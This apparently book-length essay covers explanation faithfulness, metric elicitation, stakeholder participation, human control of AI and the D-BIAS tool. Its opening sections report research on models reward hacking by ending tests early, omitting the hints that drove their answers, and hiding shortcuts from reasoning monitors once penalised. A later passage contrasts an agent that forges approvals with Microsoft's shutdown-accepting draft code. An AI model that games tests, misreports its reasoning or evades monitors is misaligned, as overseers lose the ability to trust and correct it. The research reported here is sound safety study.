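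A single kind of explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of whether this text is faithful, in which researchers inserted a hint about the answer into a question. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. This is roughly the deletion test in reverse, with an input added instead of removed. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of the time, mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of such cases.

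By that measure the reasoning was a poor explanation. But Naru News also reports OpenAI research from the same year in which written reasoning was very useful for catching a model that cheated by ending software tests early so that its work would appear to pass. A monitoring program caught 60% of these cases when given only the model's actions, and 95% when also given its reasoning. The two studies used different models and different kinds of behaviour, so the figures don't conflict. An explanation may leave out a great deal and still reveal a particular kind of cheating most of the time, at least if the model hasn't been trained on what it writes.

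### What happens when training rewards the explanation

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. Language models are trained with rewards for solving tasks, and they sometimes learn shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Google penalised these shortcuts, but in one training run the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, so the model could lose reward for what it wrote about a shortcut as well as for taking one.

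Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

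A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start and didn't mention 11 of them in its reasoning. If shortcuts grew in line with the signs of hacking, it took 126 in a similar period at the end and didn't mention about 46, roughly four times as many. A developer who judged the model's honesty by how rarely its reasoning mentioned hacking would have recorded a large improvement.

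This was a small run that was not part of any production model, and a single run could have drifted this way for other reasons. But in a similar run, after Google had stopped basing the penalty on the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drift. The OpenAI research that Naru News describes had a similar outcome. When researchers penalised a model's reasoning, the model cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer wrote about cheating.

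Goodhart's law applies here in its causal form. Talk of shortcuts was a good sign of shortcuts as long as nothing else affected it. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This is the same precaution as keeping blood tests out of the target when training a model of patients' needs. In both cases, the developer gives up a chance to improve the evidence directly so that it remains evidence. Developers can still measure faithfulness by running the hint test on a finished model and publishing the result, provided that the result doesn't become part of the reward.

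### Models that need no separate explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that banks, courts and hospitals should mostly avoid the problem of judging explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and a bank wouldn't need the complicated version. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases misdescribes one applicant in ten, and neither the applicant nor the loan officer can tell which one.

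Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation. One example predicts that a defendant will be arrested again within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Florida data that ProPublica used, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin disputes the common belief that accuracy requires complexity, at least where the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, income or prior offences.

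If that is right, the bank has a good reason to try a simple model first. It can also easily check Rudin's claim by comparing the simple model's accuracy with that of the best complicated one. The case is harder to extend to a language model that summarises a loan file, because nobody has a short list of rules that can do the same job. The apartment experiments also used the kind of model that Rudin recommends. The formula people saw was the model itself, so it was completely faithful, but they still missed its largest mistake unless something drew their attention to the odd apartment.

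Rudin's argument is about what people can check, not what they notice while making a decision. A young man who reads the rules above can see that his sex counts against him and object to it. If he were instead given a score from 1 to 10 based on a long questionnaire, his lawyer would first have to find out what had counted. But the rules wouldn't show him whether arrests are a fair proxy for crimes, a problem they share with COMPAS.

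## Could people's values be learned from them and then optimised?

The most serious challenge to Ghai's argument is that, even if Ghai is right that fairness is subjective and the usual scores leave it out, the bank could ask people what they value, turn their answers into a new score and let the software optimise that. People would supply the values, but nobody would have to check individual loans.

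Asking people directly about their values doesn't work well. Few loan officers could say whether lending to someone who defaults is five times or fifty times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. They may find it easier to choose between two concrete results. Economists and psychologists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices.

### Learning a metric from choices

Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, brought this approach to machine learning under the name of metric elicitation. A person sees the results of two versions of a model and says which version is better. In the simplest case, the program assumes that the person's metric is a weighted sum,

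score = a × TN + (1 − a) × TP,

where TP is the share of all cases that the model correctly flags, TN is the share that it correctly leaves alone, and a is an unknown weight between 0 and 1. A missed default then costs 1 − a and a wrong refusal costs a. If a is 0.1, a missed default is nine times as bad.

The bank's original model caught 80 of 100 defaulters and wrongly flagged 120 good payers. Suppose a lower cut-off would catch 90 defaulters but wrongly flag 220 good payers. An officer who prefers the original thinks catching ten more defaulters isn't worth refusing 100 more good payers, so they must consider a missed default less than ten times as bad as a wrong refusal. This one choice rules out every value of *a* below 1/11.

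The search is efficient because each weight corresponds to one cut-off. For an applicant whose probability of default is p, flagging scores (1 − a) × p on average and not flagging scores a × (1 − p). Flagging is better whenever p is greater than a, so the best cut-off is a. As the cut-off moves from 0 to 1, the score rises to a single peak at a and then falls.

To find the peak, the program takes five evenly spaced cut-offs, including both ends of the range, and the person compares each with its neighbour. The four answers show roughly where the results start getting worse, so the program can discard half the range and repeat the process on the rest. Ten rounds narrow the range about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024) and take about forty answers. One answer per round would be enough if people could reliably compare two almost identical cut-offs near the middle, but those are the comparisons they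 are most likely to get wrong.

The method assumes that the person has stable weights before the questions start, and that the answers follow those weights except when two options are nearly equal. It also assumes that the metric has a simple form. Hiranandani and colleagues cover ratios such as F1 as well as weighted sums, and *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) adds metrics with squared terms. All of these depend only on counts of right and wrong decisions. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues added considerations such as money and delay in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (2025), but tested the result on synthetic data. The metric still does not measure whether anybody can understand the model.

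#### Ten people and a cancer test

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, were the first to try the method on people. Ten volunteers compared versions of a model that diagnoses breast cancer. The program stopped when it had narrowed the weight to a range of less than 0.05, which takes five rounds, or twenty comparisons. The volunteers then made fifteen more choices, which the researchers used to check the learned metric. For nine of the ten volunteers, it matched at least 87% of these choices.

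All ten volunteers knew which mistake was worse, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. The program found a number that they could not state. This counts against the idea that a value can't be measured if people can't quantify it. The evidence is thin, though, because the volunteers were all graduates aged 25 to 28, and some of the further choices may have been so easy that a crude metric would also have predicted them. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such baseline.

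The volunteers also differed widely. Their weights imply that a missed cancer is anywhere from about twice to about 31 times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that followed one volunteer would flag a patient with a 3% chance of cancer, while a hospital that followed another would wait until the chance reached 36%. Metric elicitation can find each person's cut-off, but the hospital would still have to decide whose to use.

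#### Adding fairness

Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, extended the method to fairness. Their metric is a cost:

cost = (1 − λ) × weighted error rates + λ × weighted gaps in error rates between groups.

The program first learns the weights on errors from models that treat every group identically, so the gaps are zero. It then learns the weights on the gaps, and finally λ, which sets how much fairness counts relative to accuracy. In simulations, it recovered all of these closely, but the answers came from a computer applying a known metric. At the precision of those simulations, the procedure needs several hundred comparisons for two groups and thousands for five, because each pair of groups has its own gaps. Some of the questions would also seem bizarre to a person, because the program isolates the gaps by using imaginary models that give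 everyone in one group the same verdict.

The choice of formula also settles part of the COMPAS dispute before anyone answers a question. The formula includes only gaps in error rates, so people who think a flag should be equally reliable in each group can't express that view, however many comparisons they make.

### What happens to disagreement

Developers of language models learn preferences on a much larger scale. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that explains the choices. The scores and choices are usually linked by a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

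P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person picks A, and a lead of one point means 73%. The developer adjusts the reward model until the choices people made are as probable as possible under the formula, then trains the language model to write answers that score highly. *The Right to AI* (2025) lists this kind of training among the ways for stakeholders to influence how a model behaves.

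The formula treats disagreement between people as noise. If 60% choose A and 40% choose B, the best-fitting lead for A's score over B's is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The lead would be the same whether everyone found the answers almost equal and wavered between them, or two camps had strong, fixed and opposite preferences. In both cases, a language model that only maximised the score would always give answer A. This would matter little to people who were wavering, but the camp that wanted B would never get it.

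A developer who averages in this way has also chosen a voting rule. If everyone compares every pair of options, the fitted scores rank the options by how many comparisons each one wins. This is the ranking under the Borda rule, where each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

Voting has a difficulty of its own, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Imagine that three people rank three possible fairness rules for the bank:

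| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | A | B | C |
| Applicant | B | C | A |
| Regulator | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The Borda rule gives a three-way tie. If the bank holds a vote between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the result. Eliciting preferences more accurately would not remove the cycle, because each person's ranking is already consistent.

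Some recent work tries to preserve disagreement. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) asked 837 people which metrics they preferred for a job-matching system, then grouped people with similar preferences. The majority groups favoured performance measures, such as precision, while the minority groups favoured fairness measures. An average over all 837 would have leaned towards performance and hidden the minority groups' preference for fairness.

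*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) gives minorities a share of the outcome. It builds on a voting method for public budgets that gives each voter an equal part of the money to support projects they like, so a sizeable minority can fund something the majority would not choose. Citizens also vote on how much of the budget to reserve for broader goals and how much each goal should count. This works because a budget can be divided, whereas a bank that uses one cut-off for everybody has nothing comparable to share out.

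### A food charity whose stakeholders vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Employees chose the recipients by hand, and each could handle over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping employees, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations design an algorithm for these decisions.

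Participants first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should receive a donation. They saw facts such as the driving time, the local poverty rate and the time since each organisation's last donation. A program fitted a model to each person's answers, using a formula closely related to Bradley–Terry. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and compared them with the learned model. Ten of them felt the learned model represented them better, and five preferred their own rules. For each new donation, 23 personal models rank the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. An employee sees the top twelve and makes the final choice.

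*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), an early account of the project, reported that such models predicted people's choices with roughly 90% accuracy. When Lee and colleagues tested 14 people's models on 50 new questions, the learned models averaged 83% accuracy and the written rules 78%. For one volunteer, the learned model was right 56% of the time, little better than chance, while her own rules were right 80% of the time.

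The study gives some reason to doubt that people already have stable weights for a model to learn. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, and decided only while writing rules that size shouldn't matter. An employee emphasised travel time when comparing pairs, a task that reminded her of daily operations, but emphasised poverty and income when writing rules. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his written rules even though they predicted his answers less well than the learned model (76% against 90%). He thought that a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. If he was right, the metric that best fits a person's choices may not best reflect their values.

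Lee and colleagues then ran the combined algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The median recipient organisation received four donations, compared with two under the employees' decisions. Donations went to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and the median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5. A simulation can't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new journeys. The study also compared the algorithm with busy employees, not with an algorithm that an engineer had designed alone, so the gains may have come from using an algorithm at all rather than from participation.

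Removing one option can change the result of a Borda vote. In an example that Lee and colleagues use to explain the rule, one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a. Option b wins with three points to a's two. If c is removed, a and b tie, although neither voter has changed their mind about them. Whoever decides which organisations are eligible for a donation can therefore, by excluding one, affect which of the others receives it.

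### Negotiating what fairness means

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) explained eight fairness metrics to 18 people with no background in AI and asked which they preferred, rather than inferring a metric from their choices. The participants explored a simple credit model through charts and individual cases, ranked their three favourite metrics, and then met in three teams to agree on which to use.

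No metric had majority support. Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first. It requires equal rates of good credit ratings across groups among people who are alike in relevant ways, such as employment or savings. Six ranked counterfactual fairness first or joint first. It requires that a person's rating stay the same if only their sex or age changes. Five ranked consistency, which requires similar people to get similar ratings, first or joint first. Nobody ranked demographic parity first, although Luo and colleagues describe it as the most widely used metric in fairness research. The gap participants would accept between groups ranged from zero to 30 percentage points.

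One team narrowed the options by majority vote. Another insisted on unanimity, and everyone held to their original choices until somebody proposed a compromise. Two people dominated the third team's debate. All three teams ended up combining conditional statistical parity with counterfactual fairness, though they disagreed on which should come first, and only one team also kept consistency. A system giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third would have produced a different result, with consistency beating counterfactual fairness by 23 points to 21.

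Agreement doesn't guarantee that people have chosen a good test. The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs did not use race, so changing a patient's recorded race would have left the score the same, and the algorithm would have passed this version of counterfactual fairness. One participant came close to this objection when they noted that changing someone's age or sex barely affected the credit model, while the differences between age groups remained. The teams also didn't say how much of one kind of fairness to give up for another, so engineers still lacked a full metric.

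People's views are even harder to put into a formula when they face fewer restrictions. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) asked 30 people without AI expertise to decide which characteristics of credit applicants deserve protection, how to measure fairness for each, and how much unfairness to allow. Participants considered far more characteristics than the law protects, chose different metrics for different contexts, and allowed less unfairness than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own measures. A program that learns weights for a fixed list of groups and errors would miss much of this.

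### Participation without power

Mona Sloane and colleagues warned in 2020 against "participation washing", in which an organisation gains legitimacy by consulting people but keeps control of the decisions. Parts of the food project are open to this criticism. On average, participants thought the charity's employees should have 46% of the votes and the recipient organisations 24%. Three employees and eight recipient representatives took part, so each employee had about five times as many votes as each representative. The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that they knew little about how the deliveries worked and that the charity didn't have their contact details, so the recipient organisations spoke for them.

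Eight participants came away with a more favourable view of the charity, which participation washing could also produce. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its employees gave to poverty and access to food, and an employee learned that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed. Participants' models also influenced decisions by changing which organisations appeared at the top of the list, although the employees could still pick another organisation.

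People can help build an AI system without gaining any say in how it is run. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems that combine models contributed by many people, and suggests that the contributors' models could vote on decisions. However, the researchers assembled and operated the systems themselves, and emphasise that they did not implement collective governance. *The Right to AI* warns that people may tire of repeated consultations that lead to nothing tangible. *Power to the People?* (2022) gives Turkopticon as an example of a different kind of participation. Low-paid online workers can use this tool to evaluate employers and support one another, and its purpose is to help them rather than to improve an employer's system.

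A bank that wanted to learn its customers' values would face similar choices about power. Its loan officers see defaults, while refused applicants know how a refusal affects them, so the learned metric would depend heavily on whom the bank asked. Someone would then have to decide whether to average the answers, hold a vote or guarantee minorities some protection. These questions could themselves go to a vote, but someone would still have to choose the voters and the voting rule.

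The bank would also have to decide when to ask again, because people change their minds and Goodhart's law applies to a learned metric as much as to any other once software optimises it. Data & Society's *Governing an Algorithm in the Wild* describes how the United States replaced its algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in 2014, after more than a decade of debate and planning. The process was open to participation, included explicit discussion of the ethical questions, and used simulations and audits. The case shows that the public can help to rewrite a morally important rule, but that patients may live under the old rule for years before the new one is ready.

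People may still want somebody to check the results after an algorithm has learned their values. Almost all the participants in the food project were glad that an employee would make the final choice, even though the algorithm included their own models. They thought an employee might know things the algorithm didn't, such as which organisation "loves peaches and they make peach pies".

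## How can a system be designed to keep people in control?

A system can automate much of a task and still leave people in control. An employee at 412 Food Rescue who picks from the algorithm's top twelve recipients does much less work than before, but still decides where each donation goes. Engineers long tended to assume that people lost control whenever a machine took over some of their work, which would mean that keeping people in control requires less automation.

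### One scale or two

The best-known version of this idea is a list of ten levels of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides everything and acts without involving the person. A loan officer who has to sign each refusal works at level 5. If refusals went out at the end of the day unless the officer objected, the system would be at level 6.

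Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people had taken the list. In 2000 he and two co-authors split automation into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Shneiderman thinks that even this refinement treats full automation as the goal, and proposes giving automation and human control an axis each. The examples here are his:

| | Low automation | High automation |
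|---|---|---|
| High human control | Bicycle, piano | Lift, phone camera |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands. The user sees a live preview, decides when to take the picture, and can touch the screen to focus on a face when the camera has picked the bush in front of it.

Shneiderman also describes a pump for pain medicine that designers could build in any of the four ways. A simple drip delivers a fixed amount, with little automation or control. A more automated pump picks the dose from the time of day and body sensors, although the sensors can't measure the patient's pain. A third design lets the patient squeeze a trigger for more medicine, with a lock that prevents another dose for six to ten minutes. The fourth keeps the trigger but uses machine learning to work out a safe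 dose for that patient, while staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps. This last design can combine high control with high automation because the patient, who knows the pain best, decides when to ask for medicine, while the machine sets the dose, which it may do better than the patient could.

Shneiderman doesn't think every system belongs in the top right. People ride bicycles and play the piano partly for the satisfaction of doing it themselves, and a computer can run a predictable task such as changing gears. Too much automation can also be deadly. Boeing's 737 MAX had an automatic flight-control system that depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the system couldn't fail, so the manual didn't mention it and pilots weren't trained to override it. Too much human control can be deadly as well, so a jet's reverse thrusters won't engage until a gauge in the landing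 gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

### When the machine is faster than the person

Airbags make it difficult to combine high automation with high human control. Shneiderman writes that in such cases there is "no time for human intervention or control", and relies on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring of the devices in use. Nobody controls an airbag while it inflates, but a monitoring team that can change the design of the next one has some control over airbags. Whether automation and human control are independent therefore depends on what the person is supposed to control.

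People's control over single decisions is limited by the time they have to check them. If a loan officer needs ten minutes to examine an application properly, she can examine 48 in an eight-hour day. She can therefore check every decision if the bank's model makes 48 a day, but if it makes 480, she can check only a tenth of them properly or spend a minute on each. The bank could hire nine more officers, but then automation would save little work. For single decisions, the old scale is roughly right, in that once the officer's day is full, more automation means less control over each decision.

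Control over the model's settings doesn't shrink in the same way, because a credit committee can change the cut-off as easily for 480 applications as for 48. Shneiderman imagines this kind of control for cars in 2040, with regional centres adjusting the speeds of thousands of vehicles as air-traffic controllers do for planes. A defender of the single scale could fairly reply that the driver has lost control and someone in an office has gained a different kind.

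When a system acts too fast for people to approve each decision, they can keep some control if they are able to undo decisions afterwards. High-frequency trading programs have caused crashes that cost billions of dollars within minutes, but Shneiderman notes that market managers can often repair the damage if they have adequate logs. A bank could likewise reopen a mortgage application it wrongly refused, though the applicant may have lost the chance to buy the house by then.

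Shneiderman concedes that nobody yet has an objective measure of either axis, so a designer who claims to score high on both is hard to contradict. He also concedes that people lose skills they no longer practise and find it hard to stay alert when they rarely have to act. After five years, an officer might still have the power to overrule the model but be less able to use it well.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps, make the problem of speed worse. Gaube, Langer and colleagues warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that real-time oversight may be infeasible when several agents interact. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues have argued that developers shouldn't build fully autonomous agents.

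### From principles to requirements

Engineers need more specific guidance than "high human control". In 2019 Saleema Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction, after 49 design practitioners had tested them on 20 popular products. The guidelines cover a user's first encounter with a system, normal use, what happens when the system is wrong, and changes over time. At the bank, a new officer should learn what the model can do and how often it is wrong. When it is wrong, the officer should be able to dismiss or correct its estimate easily and find out why it made that estimate. If engineers retrain the model, they should tell the officers what has changed.

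Some of these guidelines conflict. One is that a system should learn from its user's behaviour, but a model that adjusts to every override becomes harder to predict, and Shneiderman counts predictability among the things that give people control. Another guideline is therefore to update and adapt a system cautiously, but developers have to decide how much caution is enough.

The guidelines also focus more on the user than on the purpose of the system. In *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning*, Mathewson (2019) asks engineers to begin earlier, by defining the metric they will optimise separately from their measures of success and asking the people affected how they would judge the system. Mathewson also recommends a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works backwards to find out why. At the bank, somebody might imagine a newspaper story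 about refused applicants and realise that no one had planned to collect data on them.

#### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define control without requiring a person to approve each action. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

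An airbag can meet both conditions. It inflates in the crashes its designers want it to, and an engineer who understands it can take responsibility for it. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost failed at tracking, at least if the hospitals used it to help the sickest patients, because it responded to spending. It failed even though doctors made many of the final decisions. Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept responsibility for it. A bank could fail at this if its engineers understood the model but thought lending decisions were the officers' responsibility, while the officers accepted responsibility for a model they didn't understand.

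These conditions explain how people can keep control of a system that acts too fast for them to follow, but they are harder to use as an engineering test. A bank's managers, officers and applicants may all have relevant reasons, and the tracking condition doesn't specify whose reasons should prevail when they conflict.

#### Conditions for an overseer

Gaube and 19 co-authors from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law set out more practical conditions in their framework. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene in order to reduce risk. Its effectiveness depends on how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Monitoring has three preconditions and intervention has two:

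| Precondition | What the bank would have to ask |
|---|---|
| Information availability | Do signs of a wrong estimate, such as missing records, reach the officer before the refusal goes out? |
| Information detection | Can the officer notice those signs among everything else on the screen? |
| Information interpretation | Does the officer know what they mean? |
| Oversight capability | Does the officer have the authority, skill and willingness to overrule the model? |
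| Intervention feasibility | Is there time to do it, and what does it cost? |

A large "override" button only partly helps to keep people in control, because an officer whose manager rewards fast processing has a reason not to press it.

Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, an officer corrects a single estimate. In the systemic layer, engineers review results over weeks or months and retrain the model. In the compliance layer, somebody enforces the bank's legal and contractual duties. Some faults, like those of the sepsis model, are visible only in the systemic or compliance layer.

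The framework comes with a template for recording who monitors what and who can intervene. Its developers filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were responsible for overseeing the system, so each might leave a problem to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but nobody measured whether the resulting oversight prevented more harm.

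Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, cite four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge, control over one's own behaviour (which an exhausted overseer lacks), and the intention to do the job properly, which is easy to overlook. They ran four workshops in which small groups of psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each person had 20 minutes to check the grades of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every test, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make. They also wanted a clear role, insight into how the AI graded, a meaningful contribution to the work, and contact with other overseers. The workshops suggest what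 to design for, but the groups were too small to show how much it would help.

#### Requirements for the model itself

Microsoft has drafted rules for how its models should behave when human control and performance conflict. The 37-page Humanist AI Code of Conduct is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work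 around the rules.

Suppose a bank tells an AI agent to close 500 loan files by the evening, and its rules require an officer to approve every refusal. At six o'clock, 30 refusals are still waiting for approval and the officer has gone home. Under the draft code, the agent should leave those files open. If the developer ranks control above task completion, no number of closed files can make up for a missing approval, whereas a score that gave each a weight could allow it if enough files were closed. A benchmark that counted closed files would score an agent that left the 30 open at 94% and an agent that forged the approvals at 100%.

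When Microsoft published the draft code, it had not yet used it in training, so there is no evidence on how well models would follow it. A model that always accepts shutdown is also safer only if somebody notices when to shut it down, which the code can't ensure.

### Editing the causes of bias: D-BIAS

Ghai's dissertation includes a tool that puts a person in charge of one step, removing bias from training data. In *D-BIAS*, Ghai and Mueller (2022) object that automated methods give people little idea of how the data has been changed. Their tool shows the user a diagram of what seems to cause what in the data and lets the user decide which influences are unfair.

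Their main example used data on 3,000 people from the 1994 US census. The outcome was whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, which 31% of the men and 12% of the women did.

First, a program infers a causal graph, in which each characteristic is a node and an arrow means that one influences another. It tests which characteristics are still statistically related after accounting for others. For example, if age and income were related only because older people work longer hours, the relation would disappear among people who work the same hours, and the program would draw no direct arrow. The program then uses regression to estimate the strength of each influence.

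Data of this kind often can't show which of two things causes the other, so the user corrects the graph. In the census graph, seven links had no direction, and one arrow ran from marital status to gender, which is wrong because marrying doesn't change a person's gender. Ghai and Mueller reversed the arrow. After each correction, the tool shows whether the new graph fits the data better or worse.

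The user then asks for every path from gender to income. There were four, through marital status, type of employer and hours worked. Ghai and Mueller thought it reasonable for hours to affect income, but not for gender to affect hours or type of employer. They also deleted the arrow from gender to marital status, because most men in the data were married and most women were single, which they attributed to a skewed sample. Users can weaken an arrow with a slider instead of deleting it.

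Finally, the tool simulates new data. For a numerical characteristic with causes x₁, x₂ and so on, the new value is

y = Σ αᵢβᵢxᵢ + ε + Σ (1 − αᵢ)βᵢrᵢ,

where βᵢ is the original strength of each arrow, ε is a constant from the regression, and αᵢ is the slider setting: 1 leaves the arrow alone, 0 deletes it and 2 doubles it. Each rᵢ is a random number with the same average and spread as xᵢ. When the user deletes the arrow from gender to hours, the tool in effect gives each person the influence of a randomly drawn gender, so hours still vary but no longer depend on the person's own. The tool recalculates only the characteristics downstream of an edited arrow, and rescales them to stay close to their original distribution.

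In the new census data, 21% of women earned more than $50,000, and the gap between men and women had shrunk from 19 percentage points to 6. Ghai and Mueller then trained models on three datasets before and after using the tool. Even for the "before" models, they had removed gender or race from the inputs. The gaps are in percentage points.

| Data | Accuracy | Gap in share with the outcome | Gap in false negative rates | Gap in false positive rates |
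|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic hiring records (gender) | 77% → 77% | 11.1 → 1.7 | 14.3 → 1.4 | 6.8 → 3.6 |
| Census incomes (gender) | 82% → 75% | 19.3 → 6.2 | 18.0 → 2.3 | 22.5 → 1.9 |
| COMPAS (race) | 67% → 63% | 12.1 → 11.1 | 23.1 → 0.7 | 16.9 → 1.6 |

Ghai and Mueller call the loss of accuracy small, but on the census data the error rate rose from 18% to 25%. They measured accuracy against the original outcomes, which the user had just altered for being partly unfair, so some loss is to be expected if the tool works. The loss would still matter to a lender, because borrowers repay or default in the real world, not the simulated one.

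The COMPAS row also shows that the conflict between definitions of fairness remains when the tool is used. The error rates became nearly equal, while the shares of each group who reoffend stayed 11 points apart. By Chouldechova's identity, a flag must then be less reliable in the group with the lower share. None of the five fairness metrics in D-BIAS would show the user this.

#### What ten users thought

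Ghai and Mueller asked eight graduate students and two software engineers to reduce bias in the census data with D-BIAS and with an automated tool, in random order. The automated tool was a mock-up with a single button for removing bias. Its results matched the best D-BIAS could do, so that any difference in people's opinions would come from how they had worked with each tool.

All ten participants completed their tasks in D-BIAS after a short tutorial. On average, they trusted it more, understood better what it had done, and felt more accountable for the result. One said, "It feels like I have a say". On average, they also found it harder to use and more mentally demanding. These differences were all statistically significant, despite the small sample.

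Because both tools were designed to produce the same data, the study can't show whether people remove bias better than software does. Control raised trust although the results were no better, which resembles the finding that people use a forecasting model more when they can adjust it. The study measured accountability partly by asking who deserved the credit or blame. This captures a feeling of responsibility but doesn't show that anybody could hold these users to account.

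#### When the user is biased

People can use this tool to add bias as well as remove it. Ghai and Mueller showed this by doubling the strength of the arrows from gender to marital status and from marital status to income. In the resulting data, only 1% of women earned more than $50,000, compared with 38% of men, so the gap grew from 19 points to 37. Two of the ten participants worried about such misuse. A user could also do harm by leaving an unfair arrow in place, either on purpose or because it looked normal to them.

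Ghai and Mueller reply that organisations should choose users carefully, and can check the system's logs and hold people responsible for what they did or failed to do. The log view shows only the arrows that the user added, deleted or changed in strength, so an auditor would see at once that somebody had doubled the influence of gender. This is an advantage over a biased decision made in someone's head. The automated methods they compare with D-BIAS also depend on a judgement about what is fair. Earlier methods based on causal graphs assume that somebody already knows which influences are fair, while D-BIAS at least makes the user state it.

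The log records that the user deleted the arrow from gender to hours worked, but the auditor still has to decide whether that was right, which is what people disagreed about in the first place. The log view also covers only the stage at which users remove bias. A user who deleted the same arrow earlier, while "correcting" the graph, could hide a path from gender to income before anyone looked for it. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the corrected graph with the one the program first produced.

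### Teaching a model that explains itself

People can also exercise control while a model is learning. In active learning, a program picks the examples that would teach the model most, often those it is least sure about, and asks a person to label them. The person usually sees only a stream of difficult cases and cannot tell what the model has learned. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), Ghai and four co-authors tried showing people what the model had learned. One group of participants only labelled examples, a second also saw the model's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with explanations. Participants judged the model early and late in its training.

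Explanations helped people calibrate their trust in the model, trusting it less while it was poor and more once it had improved. They also prompted people to give richer feedback than a label, such as a comment that the model was giving too much weight to some characteristic. An engineer could use such a comment to correct the model's reasoning directly instead of waiting for enough labels to correct it.

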